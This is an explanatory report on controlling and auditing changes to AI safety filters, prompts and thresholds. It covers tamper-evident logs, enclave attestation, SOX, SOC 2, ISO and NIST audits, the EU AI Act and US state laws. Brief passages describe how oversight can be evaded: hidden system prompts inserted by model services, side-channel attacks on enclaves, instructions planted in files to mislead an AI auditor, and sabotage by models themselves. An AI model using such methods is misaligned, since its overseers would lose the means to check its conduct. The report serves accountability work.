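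gittuf adds little overhead. In tests on two large repositories, it increased storage by 0.7% to 3.6% and took less than 0.6 seconds to verify each push. Verifying 1,000 pushes at once, with detailed rules for individual folders, would take about seven minutes. Safety settings change far less often than the code in those repositories.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues also examined seven past attacks and concluded that gittuf could have protected against all of them. In one, an attacker used an administrator's password to take over the GitHub account of Gentoo, a version of Linux, and remove its developers. A policy that requires several owners' signatures would have limited what the attacker could do with one stolen password. However, this was an analysis on paper, and gittuf still accepts a weaker policy if enough owners sign it, although everyone can see the new policy.

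gittuf is also still fairly new. Bloomberg was testing it in 2025, and OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* announced that the foundation had since promoted the project to its next stage of maturity. One practical problem is that many developers accept changes by clicking a button on GitHub, which has no key under the gittuf policy and so can't sign the log entry for them.

Somebody also has to check the evidence before a version goes live. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a gate that checks signatures and provenance "when present", then allows, quarantines or blocks an AI component. For a safety filter, missing evidence should block the change, because otherwise an attacker can avoid the check by leaving the evidence out.

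### From the repository to the running system

These records all cover files, and the live system can differ from them. When an engineer changes a threshold in a web console, Git doesn't record the change. The company can have the console send every change to the tamper-evident log, with the editor's name and the old and new values. It can also compare the live settings with the approved files every few minutes and alert someone to any difference. Such an alert would remind people that Omar's 3 a.m. edit still needs a review.

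Prompts are harder to compare because software often assembles them from parts for each request. If ten feature flags each add or remove a paragraph, there are 1,024 possible prompts, and the repository may not contain any of them whole. *A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching a hash to each prompt, based on its content and origin, so that the system can reject altered prompts. That protects each part but doesn't show that anyone reviewed the combination. A company could also hash the assembled prompt before adding the user's data, and send a reviewer any combination that nobody has tested.

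Outsiders have less evidence, since a company may run a different prompt from the one it publishes. xAI, for example, updated its public copy by hand. *AgentProv* (2026) reports a scan of 75 model services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The scan compared the services' counts of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and found that 44% of the services deviated from the model's official format. Some had inserted hidden system prompts. Token counts can reveal extra text but not what it says, and they can't detect a substitute of the same length.

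Run-time attestation aims to provide direct proof. It relies on an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects a program even from the machine's other software. The enclave hashes the program as it loads, and the hardware signs a statement of what is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this to prove that an AI agent's replies had passed through a particular safety filter:

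1. The developer publishes a program that contains the filter and its configuration, and loads it into an enclave.
2. The developer's private agent, including its system prompt, runs under that program's control.
3. With each reply, the user can get a signed statement that contains the program's hash and a hash of the request and reply.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the public version.

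The check detected every simulated attack, including 10 attempts to run a modified filter and 100 attempts to alter a reply. Responses took 34% longer on average. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one. The large models ran elsewhere.

The proof covers only what the enclave hashed. If the published program contains the threshold, raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 changes the hash and the user's check fails. If the program instead reads the threshold from a dashboard after it starts, an engineer can raise the value without changing the hash. The proof also excludes the system prompt, since the design lets developers keep it secret.

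In the experiments, the program sent text through OpenRouter to a safety classifier on an outside service. The enclave could prove that the program made the call, but not that the service ran the genuine classifier. A genuine filter can also be weak (this one caught only 54% of unsafe content), and a dishonest developer can study a public filter to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

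*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is meant to let customers check the hidden prompt as well as the model behind an individual reply, without relying on special hardware. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation used particular secret inputs without revealing them. Calibration on five models produced no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks. But a customer could know that the hidden prompt hasn't changed without knowing whether it instructs the model to ignore the owner's critics.

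*Attestable Audits* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a system is any good. Its prototype runs safety tests inside an enclave and publishes the results in a public registry, so users can check that they are reaching the model that passed. A company could test its whole product this way, including the prompt and filters. Every edit would then need a new test before users' checks succeeded again, which would be a problem for urgent overnight changes unless the company had already tested a range of stricter thresholds.

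Enclaves also have flaws. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that researchers have broken into them through side channels, which are clues such as timing that a computer gives off as it works. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify how a closed model was trained, even in an enclave, because they lack the data and code to compare. Similarly, the hash of a secret filter can show outsiders that the filter hasn't changed, but not what it does.

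### Stolen keys, bad decisions and unread logs

Someone who steals a signing key can produce signatures identical to the owner's. If a change needs two people's signatures, the thief needs a second key. gittuf also lets an owner use one key for daily work and another for policy changes, so the more powerful key is exposed less often. The log helps investigators after a theft because a thief can backdate an edit but can't insert it among older entries, so they know to search the entries added after the theft.

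GitHub's "Verified" mark is less helpful after a key theft, because GitHub keeps the mark on old commits even after someone revokes the key. This is reasonable, since legitimate commits shouldn't lose their mark whenever an employee replaces a key, but investigators have to compare each commit with the date of the theft.

Another objection is that an accurate record can describe a bad decision. If two employees approve an exemption for the chief executive's friend, their signatures are valid, the history is intact and the live system matches the approved files. The record can't prevent this, but it makes it hard for the employees to deny their part later or blame a colleague.

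That benefit depends on someone reading the log, and so does detecting tampering, as Crosby and Wallach point out. Certificate Transparency gives domain owners a reason to look, because a false certificate carries their name. Nobody has a similar reason to read a log of safety edits, so the company has to assign someone. Software can check the proofs every day and list the edits that loosened protection for a person to read. Sampling would be a poor substitute, because an auditor who reads a random 10% of entries has only a 41% chance of seeing at least one of five improper exemptions.

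### Keeping filters secret

A company can keep its trigger phrases and customers' names secret and still publish hashes of its log. Haber and Stornetta's customers sent the time-stamping service only a hash of each document, so even the service never saw the document. An AI company could publish its log's root hash every day. If a regulator later asked what the weapons threshold was on March 3, the company would have to produce the original entry, because an invented one wouldn't match the hash published that day.

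A published hash can reveal a short setting. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, so an outsider could hash all of them and see which one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it and revealing the number only to the auditor. It should also publish hashes on a fixed schedule, because attackers could infer from a burst of new hashes at 3 a.m. that someone had noticed them.

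A published hash has little use until someone allowed to see the contents checks them. If the company won't show its files to a human auditor, an AI system might be able to inspect them instead. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a design in which an AI auditor reads private files inside an enclave and may answer each question only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The company must supply a hash of every file before the audit starts, so it can't swap files halfway through.

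The company could still plant instructions in its files to mislead the AI auditor, and according to the paper, blocking such text would make the audit less accurate. True-or-false answers can also reveal secrets. Seven well-chosen questions are enough to work out a threshold to two decimal places, so the company and the regulator would need to agree on the questions in advance.

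## Change control under SOX, SOC 2 and ISO standards

Accountants and certification bodies already inspect change records at many technology companies, under rules written mainly to protect investors and data. These rules all require some control over changes, but few mention anything like a safety filter, and a company often decides whether its filters are in scope.

| Regime | Who must follow it | What it covers | What an auditor tests | Is a safety threshold inside? |
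|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), section 404 | Companies that report to US securities regulators, with exemptions | Controls over financial reporting | Changes to software that produces financial figures | Usually not |
| SOC 2, criterion CC8.1 | Nobody by law, but business customers often ask for it | The service that the company describes | Whether staff authorized, tested and approved changes | Only if the description includes it |
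| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Nobody by law | Information security, within a scope the company sets | Whether procedures exist and staff follow them | Possibly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody by law | Management of AI systems, including their effects on people | How the company assesses and controls AI risks | Probably, but with no fixed rule about approval |
| NIST SP 800-53, CM-3 and CM-5 | US federal agencies, and contractors who run systems for them | The agency's information systems | Review of changes and limits on who can make them | Only if the organization lists it |

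### Why Sarbanes-Oxley rarely reaches a safety prompt

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Act, and its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) describes the Act's two main duties. Under section 404(a), managers must assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor must attest to that assessment.

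These duties cover software that the accounts depend on. Suppose an AI developer charges $10 per million tokens, and a program counts the tokens, multiplies them by the price and sends the total to the accounts. An engineer who changes the 10 to a 1 makes the company record a tenth of what its customers owe. Auditors therefore check who can change the program, who approved each change and whether anyone tested it.

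Raising a filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 lets the service answer more requests and may increase its revenue, but the accounts still record that revenue correctly. Editing a system prompt doesn't make the accounts inaccurate either.

A few cases are borderline. If flagged requests go to a cheaper model, the customer's bill depends on the record of which model answered. That record is in scope, but the threshold for flagging probably isn't, because the bill will be right at any threshold as long as the record is accurate. If one admin tool stores both prices and thresholds, an auditor may test the approval rules for the whole tool, which would incidentally cover safety edits. If a harmful answer led to an expensive lawsuit, Section 404 would require controls to make sure the company reports the liability properly, but not controls to prevent the answer.

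Disclosure to investors has a similar focus. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

### When the duties begin for Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). On the form's cover, the company marked itself as a "non-accelerated filer", a category exempt from the auditor's attestation.

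The exemption is temporary. Under current rules, a company becomes a large accelerated filer, which needs the attestation, once it has reported to the SEC for 12 months, filed one annual report and reached a public float (the value of shares held by outsiders) of at least $700 million. Companies with very low revenue are excepted. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, so only the 12 months of reporting and the annual report remain. Anthropic did not check the box for "emerging growth company", a status that can postpone the attestation for about five years, but only for companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion.

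Item 308 of the SEC's disclosure rules, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a newly listed company leave both management's assessment and the auditor's attestation out of its first annual report, as long as it tells readers they are missing.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much longer wait for the attestation. According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), no company would become a large accelerated filer until it had reported for at least 60 consecutive months, and the float threshold would rise to $2 billion. The wait would apply regardless of a company's size, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes that managers would still have to make their own assessment.

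If Anthropic's financial year is the calendar year, the dates work out as follows.

| Annual report | Current rules | SEC's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| For 2026, filed in early 2027 | Neither | Neither |
| For 2027, filed in early 2028 | Managers' assessment and auditor's attestation | Managers' assessment only |
| For 2031, filed in early 2032 | Both | Both |

Some work starts sooner. Deloitte's *6.11 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* advises newly public companies to be ready to evaluate their financial controls every quarter. Section 302 of the act also requires their executives to certify that the company's disclosure controls are effective. Deloitte's *7.5 Internal Controls and Procedures* adds that companies must disclose any change during the quarter that materially affected their financial controls. An AI company preparing for this might well tighten its approval rules for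 all software at once, but the timetable doesn't require it to include the weapons filter in either 2028 or 2032.

### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the company designed its controls as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

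SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorize, design, test, approve and implement changes to its infrastructure, data, software and procedures to meet its objectives. This wording is broad enough to cover a threshold, which is part of the software. The objectives narrow the requirement, because the auditor judges the controls against the commitments in the company's own description of its service. If the company promises there to keep customers' data secure but doesn't mention harmful answers, the auditor has little reason to treat an unreviewed threshold edit as a failure. The description could also cover a developer platform but not the public chatbot.

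ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside body certifies companies that meet it. Three of the controls in its 2022 edition bear on safety settings:

- **5.3, segregation of duties:** the company separates conflicting duties and areas of responsibility.
- **8.9, configuration management:** it documents, monitors and reviews the configuration of its hardware, software, services and networks.
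- **8.32, change management:** changes to its information systems go through a set procedure.

A threshold fits under the second and third controls. But the company defines which parts of its business the certificate covers, and it can exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion. The standard is also meant to protect information. Theft of customer records is clearly the kind of harm it addresses, but a filter can let through instructions for a weapon without leaking any information.

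ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a better fit because it covers the management of AI systems, including harm to individuals and society. A certified company must assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. It must also control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The company decides which changes are significant, much as the AI developers do under their own safety frameworks, though an edit that tripled the number of missed weapons requests ought to count. The standard also doesn't require a second person to approve each edit, so a company could let one engineer change a threshold alone and still comply, if it had assessed and accepted that risk.

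### NIST's controls and the unfinished AI overlays

CM-3 in NIST's catalogue is the most detailed of these requirements. An organization must decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change for its effect on security and privacy, record the decision, and keep the records. A designated group, such as a change advisory board, oversees the process. CM-5 requires the organization to restrict who can make changes, both physically and through the software. A stricter version of CM-5 that requires dual authorization is optional, since it isn't in any of NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

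The organization chooses what CM-3 covers, as with NIST's separation controls, so an agency could exclude its chatbot's prompt. Reviewers of a prompt edit must consider security and privacy, but they might not consider whether the edit will lead the chatbot to help someone make a poison.

NIST has been developing overlays that adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) proposes one each for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. (The project had "AI" in its name until October 20, 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order.) The plan lists configuration settings, model weights and data among the components the overlays may address.

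NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the financial year that began in October 2025, but a year later the newest draft on the project's page was still an outline from January 2026. NIST (2026) was asking for comments on the outline's basic structure and on which controls to add. The outline covers predictive AI, which arguably includes safety classifiers because they predict whether text is harmful. For developers, NIST (2025) planned to match the catalogue's controls to existing guidance on secure development and misuse, "resources pending". Organizations will be free to use all, part or none of the finished overlays.

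### Auditing the threshold change

Suppose the invented company that raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 puts its safety filters within the scope of a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Over six months its staff made 1,200 changes, of which 40 affected safety settings. The auditor tests them in four steps:

1. **List the changes.** The auditor asks for every change in the period, and watches an employee export the list so that nobody can quietly shorten it.
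2. **Draw a sample.** She picks 25 changes at random.
3. **Match the records.** For each change, she finds the author, the approver, the test results and the deployment, and compares names and times.
4. **Record exceptions.** She notes anything missing or out of order, with the company's explanation.

The threshold change happens to be in her sample.

| Record | What she finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
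| Author | A product engineer proposed the edit on March 3 | Matches the ticket |
| Test | The test run finished at 11:00 on March 4, on the final version | Passed |
| Approver | A safety reviewer approved it at 14:20 on March 4 | A different person, with the right role |
| Deployment | The new threshold went live at 13:50 on March 4 | Exception: 30 minutes before approval |

The exception is more serious than the half hour suggests. If the deployment software was supposed to wait for approval, it may also have deployed other changes before they were approved, and the auditor will probably test more changes.

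She doesn't judge whether fewer false alarms justified missing 1,000 more requests a day. If the reviewer had approved the edit an hour earlier, it would have passed with no exceptions.

A sample of 25 changes is reasonably good at finding widespread problems but poor at finding rare ones. If 5% of changes lacked proper approval, the sample would include at least one of them about 72% of the time. But it has about a 2% chance of including any particular edit, and a 42% chance of including none of the 40 safety edits. The company could fix this cheaply by asking the auditor to check all 40.

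### Changes that never reach the sample

The larger problem is in the first step. If the list comes from the ticket system, it contains only changes that somebody opened a ticket for. If engineers also put 30 unreviewed edits live directly through a web console, the auditor could examine all 1,200 listed changes and still report no exceptions.

She can find such edits by working back from the running system. If the threshold was 0.50 on January 1 and 0.70 on June 30, she should find a ticket that explains the difference. This comparison misses a threshold that someone raised to 0.90 in March and restored in April, and any exemption that started and ended between the two dates. To find those, she also needs the console's own history, from storage that the engineers can't edit.

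Building the list from the live system would have caught some of the Grok incidents better than others. An auditor checking the prompt's history might have found that the February 2025 edit had no approval, but only months after users noticed the edit. If colleagues had approved the code update behind the July failure, the auditor would have matched the approval to the deployment and raised no issue.

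Under Sarbanes-Oxley, managers assess their controls as of the last day of the financial year, and Item 308 bars them from calling the controls effective if a material weakness remains on that date. A company that let anyone edit its billing software in March can therefore fix the problem by December and report effective controls, though it may have to disclose the fix in a quarterly report. This timing leaves another gap for safety filters, where the months before the fix matter most.

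### Does certification improve practice?

The SEC believes an auditor's attestation makes managers' reports on their controls more reliable and may uncover a material weakness that managers missed or played down. In 2020 it did not exempt more companies, partly because it feared their accounts would become less reliable. A 2011 staff study found that compliance costs rose steeply at first, then fell significantly after a new auditing standard was introduced. It recommended no change to which companies must comply.

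In its 2026 proposal, the SEC now argues that lower costs for companies would justify any loss of assurance to investors. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that the plan would make going without attestation the default for about 81% of the companies analyzed. Audit firms also want to keep the requirement, but they stand to lose more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. That interest is a reason to give their opinion less weight than evidence of errors found, though it doesn't make them wrong.

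All of this evidence concerns accounts, where auditors can compare a reported figure with invoices and bank records. It is weak evidence about safety settings, which have no comparable external records. The effect of voluntary certification is even harder to evaluate because companies with good controls can earn a certificate more easily, so certified companies could have fewer bad changes even if certification did nothing. Nobody appears to have measured whether certification leads AI companies to make fewer harmful changes.

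Critics argue that audits reward paperwork, and the threshold example partly supports them. The auditor checks that a reviewer approved the edit, but can't tell from the record whether the reviewer read it. He and colleagues counted approvals that reviewers gave without comment, and an auditor matching names and times could have accepted all of them. Staff who know that a missing signature counts against them, but a careless one doesn't, will focus on getting signatures rather than on reviewing carefully.

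Besides reviewing paperwork, an AI company's auditor could test the controls directly, as auditors did when they tried the NSA's server racks. For example, she could watch an engineer try to loosen a dummy filter alone. She could also give an independent safety specialist the evidence behind 20 approved edits, without the original decisions, and count how many the specialist would have refused.

Even a routine audit requires a company to produce a full list of its changes, and the company may never have had one before. A customer relying on a certificate should still read its scope and ask the auditor whether the list came from tickets or from the running system.

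## Configuration changes under the EU AI Act and other AI laws

A company can keep its safety filters out of a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate by describing its service narrowly. AI laws give companies less control over what is covered, and they impose two duties. A duty to control changes governs how staff handle an edit, such as who approves it and what record they keep. A duty to reassess risk requires the company to check that the system is still safe after certain changes. A company can fulfill either duty without the other. For example, it might reassess its product every month but let one engineer edit thresholds alone.

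For configuration changes, AI laws mostly require reassessment. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. This rule applies only to using the system, so it doesn't stop one person from changing the score at which the software declares a match.

### Substantial modification

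The Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. These systems include AI in some products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so suppose the invented company also sells a hiring assistant that ranks job candidates. A filter holds back discriminatory assessments, and raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 would increase the share of these assessments it misses from 5% to 15%.

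The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment. This shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a change after release is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
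- The change affects compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The second condition is hard to apply to a threshold. The definition covers a change if compliance "is affected", whereas Recital 128 covers one that "may affect" compliance. On the narrow reading, the company could test the hiring filter at 0.70, conclude that the assistant is still accurate enough, and proceed without a new assessment. On the wide reading, a possible problem is enough to require one. A recital helps courts interpret an article but can't override it, which favors the narrow reading.

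"Affected" is also ambiguous. It could cover any change in how well the system meets the requirements, including an improvement such as a stricter filter, or only a change for the worse. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, traces the concept to the EU's general guide to product rules. The test in that guide is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk, so tightening a filter usually would not count. It might count if the stricter filter also held back fair assessments of older candidates.

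CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data, and CERRE does not settle whether it is a substantial modification. CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that could alter a system's risks, including reconfigured filters, changed safety thresholds and system prompts that "unlock new capabilities". A prompt that gives the assistant a new tool fits that last description better than one that shortens its replies.

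The paper also argues that routine updates should stay outside the rule, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the paper's series, and such companies would benefit from a lighter rule. But the paper does suggest periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, as a possible safeguard against gradual drift.

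A new assessment may also be less demanding than it sounds. Under the general product guide, a company needn't repeat tests of anything the change didn't affect. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers assess most Annex III systems, including hiring systems, without an outside body. The company could therefore reassess its looser filter without anyone outside knowing.

### Approval in advance

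Because the definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes, a provider can assess a range of settings at the start. Article 43 adds an exception for systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined and documented the changes in advance. The better reading is that any provider can plan changes this way, because the definition isn't limited to learning systems. One could also read Article 43 as the only route for planned changes, which would leave out a threshold that an engineer edits by hand.

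For the hiring filter, the plan might allow thresholds between 0.45 and 0.55, provided that someone outside the product team first tests the filter on 2,000 discriminatory assessments and it misses no more than 140. The edit to 0.70 would fail because it is outside that range and the filter would miss about 300. A plan that allowed any value from 0 to 1 would be useless as a safeguard, and a regulator could reasonably object that the provider had not assessed most of that range.

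The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device makers a similar arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. This is a good model for safety thresholds, since the slow review happens once and each later edit needs only a quick check against the plan. Unlike a device maker, however, the provider of a hiring system in the EU would approve its own plan.

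Prompts are harder to plan for because nobody can list every sentence staff might add. A plan could instead specify the tests that any new wording must pass.

Advance approval can also miss effects on other systems. CERRE imagines a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' risk before surgery and another vendor's system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, and the second system's alarms become less reliable, although nobody has edited that system and both vendors have followed the rules.

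### Procedures and logs

The Act's clearest duty to control changes is in Article 17. It requires providers of high-risk systems to have written "procedures for the management of modifications" (as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 17 Quality Management System*), but doesn't specify who must approve a modification. A company could comply with a procedure that lets one engineer edit a filter alone and record the reason, though a regulator might doubt that this was rigorous enough for a hiring system.

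Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, this includes events relevant to identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. A narrow reading covers only events in the system's operation, such as a sudden change in the candidates it rejects, so a company could log every ranking the assistant produced without recording who changed its filter. A wider reading also covers an administrator's edits. This seems more sensible for thresholds, because the edit is the event most likely to result in such a modification.

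### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same happens to a customer that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose, for example by using a general chatbot to build a tool that filters job applicants. The original company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider technical documents, information about known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

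One member of a retailer's personnel staff could therefore give the retailer all these duties by changing a setting, so the retailer has good reason to require a second person's approval, preferably from someone who knows the terms of the vendor's assessment. The vendor keeps the duties if its assessment covered the new value. Otherwise, the retailer may be responsible for a system it doesn't fully understand. CERRE points out that vendors choose how widely to draw the first assessment, which affects how much work falls on their customers. The paper also finds that customers have no direct duty to tell the vendor about a modification, so both may be unaware that the responsibility has moved.

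### Which dates apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as the reasons.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definition of substantial modification | February 2, 2025 |
| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | August 2, 2026, but with little to assess until the requirements apply |
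| Ban on certain systems that make sexual images | December 2, 2026 |
| Requirements, logs, procedures and customers' duties, for Annex III systems such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| The same, for AI in products under EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.) The EU did not make clear whether this phrase means something different from "substantial modification". Raising the hiring threshold in 2028 could end the exemption if the design includes the filter's settings. If the design means only the model and the software, a company could loosen the filter for years and stay exempt. The first reading protects candidates better, but it might discourage a company from adding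 a new safeguard to an old system.

### When an inadequate filter makes a system illegal

The ban that began on December 2, 2026 covers AI systems of any risk level that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to produce this material, or if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from it without significant technical changes. The regulation's recitals list prompt design, content classifiers and filters among the possible safeguards. A single edit to safety configuration could therefore make a legal product illegal.

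The Act is less clear about what happens if the company weakens the filter after launch. It defines "placing on the market" as *first* making a system available, so a company might argue that a product with adequate safeguards on its first day stays legal. But the ban also requires safeguards that "correct observed or reported misuse", and a company can correct misuse only after people have started using the product. Under the recitals, a company should also take corrective measures when users get around the safeguards. It would be odd to require a company to fix a filter that users had bypassed but allow the company to disable it.

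### General-purpose models

A public chatbot usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare a change against, so the rules on substantial modification don't fit it well. Different rules cover the general-purpose model it runs on. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds parts such as a user interface.

Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose AI models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must assess and mitigate the risks that come from developing and using them. A filter against help with biological weapons is one of the main ways to reduce the risks from use. This is a reason to read the duty as covering filters, although a company could argue that its filters and prompts belong to the system and not the model. If filters fell outside the duty, a company could release a model with an excellent filter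 and remove it the next day without breaching Article 55.

The EU's Code of Practice explains how providers can comply with the AI Act, but it binds only the companies that sign it. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and must update the report when there are reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI adopted the same threshold in its framework. A configuration change that triples the number of missed weapons requests should meet this threshold. Adding an instruction to shorten replies usually wouldn't, unless testing showed that it also weakened refusals.

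Delaney and colleagues describe three other parts of the Code that bear on safety settings:

- **Insiders:** signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage carried out by models themselves.
- **Security:** the report must describe all the security measures the company has put in place.
- **Oversight by AI:** the report must describe how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or test other models. That would seem to include using it to review safety edits.

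An employee who secretly exempts a friend from a filter is an insider in the ordinary sense. The Code may require protection against such an employee, depending on whether "sabotage" includes weakening a safeguard while leaving the model intact. Delaney and colleagues define the threat broadly enough to include misuse by staff, but they wrote their guide partly to go beyond the legal minimum.

A business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a safeguard might significantly change the systemic risk without affecting generality or capabilities. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must keep a model compliant after smaller changes. It is possible that nobody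 has to update the model's documentation after such changes.

### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendments also gave the AI Office supervision of many AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. National authorities still supervise most systems that one company builds on another's model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect offices, copy records, and order a company to explain its system and preserve documents. These powers would let it find out who raised a threshold and whether anyone else agreed to the change, as long as the company had recorded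 this. A company that defies an order faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding. If it investigated a chatbot whose filter one employee had disabled, the company could offer to require two people to approve every change to the filter. Once the AI Office accepted the offer, the company could be fined for breaking its promise. This is probably the most direct way for EU law to produce a two-person rule, although it would come only after something had gone wrong.

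### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have largely the same text. The Californian law, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large developers of frontier models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for what the developer promises. If an employee loosens a weapons filter without a second person's approval, the company breaches its legal duty to follow its framework only if the framework requires that approval. The laws may therefore discourage companies from putting strict controls in writing.

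California also requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer has to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial. The law's wording most naturally covers changes to the model itself, such as further training, but not changes to safeguard thresholds. A broader reading would include thresholds by treating the model and its safeguards as one product, since the safeguards largely determine what the public can do with the model.

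Both laws also cover internal use. Developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a frontier model extensively inside the company, and report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues count staff running a public model with reduced filters as internal use. On that view, the report should cover switching off a filter for a team of the company's own researchers, but not for an outside customer.

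Incident reporting rules apply when there is harm or the threat of it. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, and the EU's Code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. An unauthorized edit that hasn't yet hurt anyone may not count as an incident, so these deadlines do little to expose bad edits early.

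### Platforms under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess their risks every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This is one of the few legal duties to reassess before a change reaches users. The 2026 amendments make these assessments, along with the platform's safeguards and audits, the starting point for examining AI built into a platform, such as Grok in X.

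The duty depends on what counts as a function. A new button that edits photographs of people clearly does. Loosening the button's filter arguably adds a function too. If the old filter blocked all sexual images, removing it lets users do something they couldn't do before, and the effect on the people in the photographs is the same as if the platform had launched a new tool. A platform could argue that it added no function because the button was already there.

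The Commission enforces both laws, but according to the recitals it needs the company's agreement to use information gathered under one to enforce the other. If a platform supplied a log of prompt edits for its risk assessment, the Commission might therefore be unable to use that log in a case under the AI Act.

### Three edits under each law

The table applies these rules to three edits. The high-risk row is about the hiring assistant, and the other rows are about a public chatbot. In those rows, the threshold edit changes the chatbot's weapons filter, unless the row is about sexual images.

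| Law | Threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.70 | One prompt line that shortens replies | Filter off for one customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk system (from December 2027) | Probably a substantial modification, unless planned | Unclear, since shorter explanations may weaken human oversight | Disputed, unless planned |
| AI Act, model with systemic risk | The company should update its report | Usually nothing | Depends on what the customer can do with the model |
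| AI Act, ban on sexual images | Illegal if the remaining safeguards are inadequate | Usually nothing | Possibly illegal |
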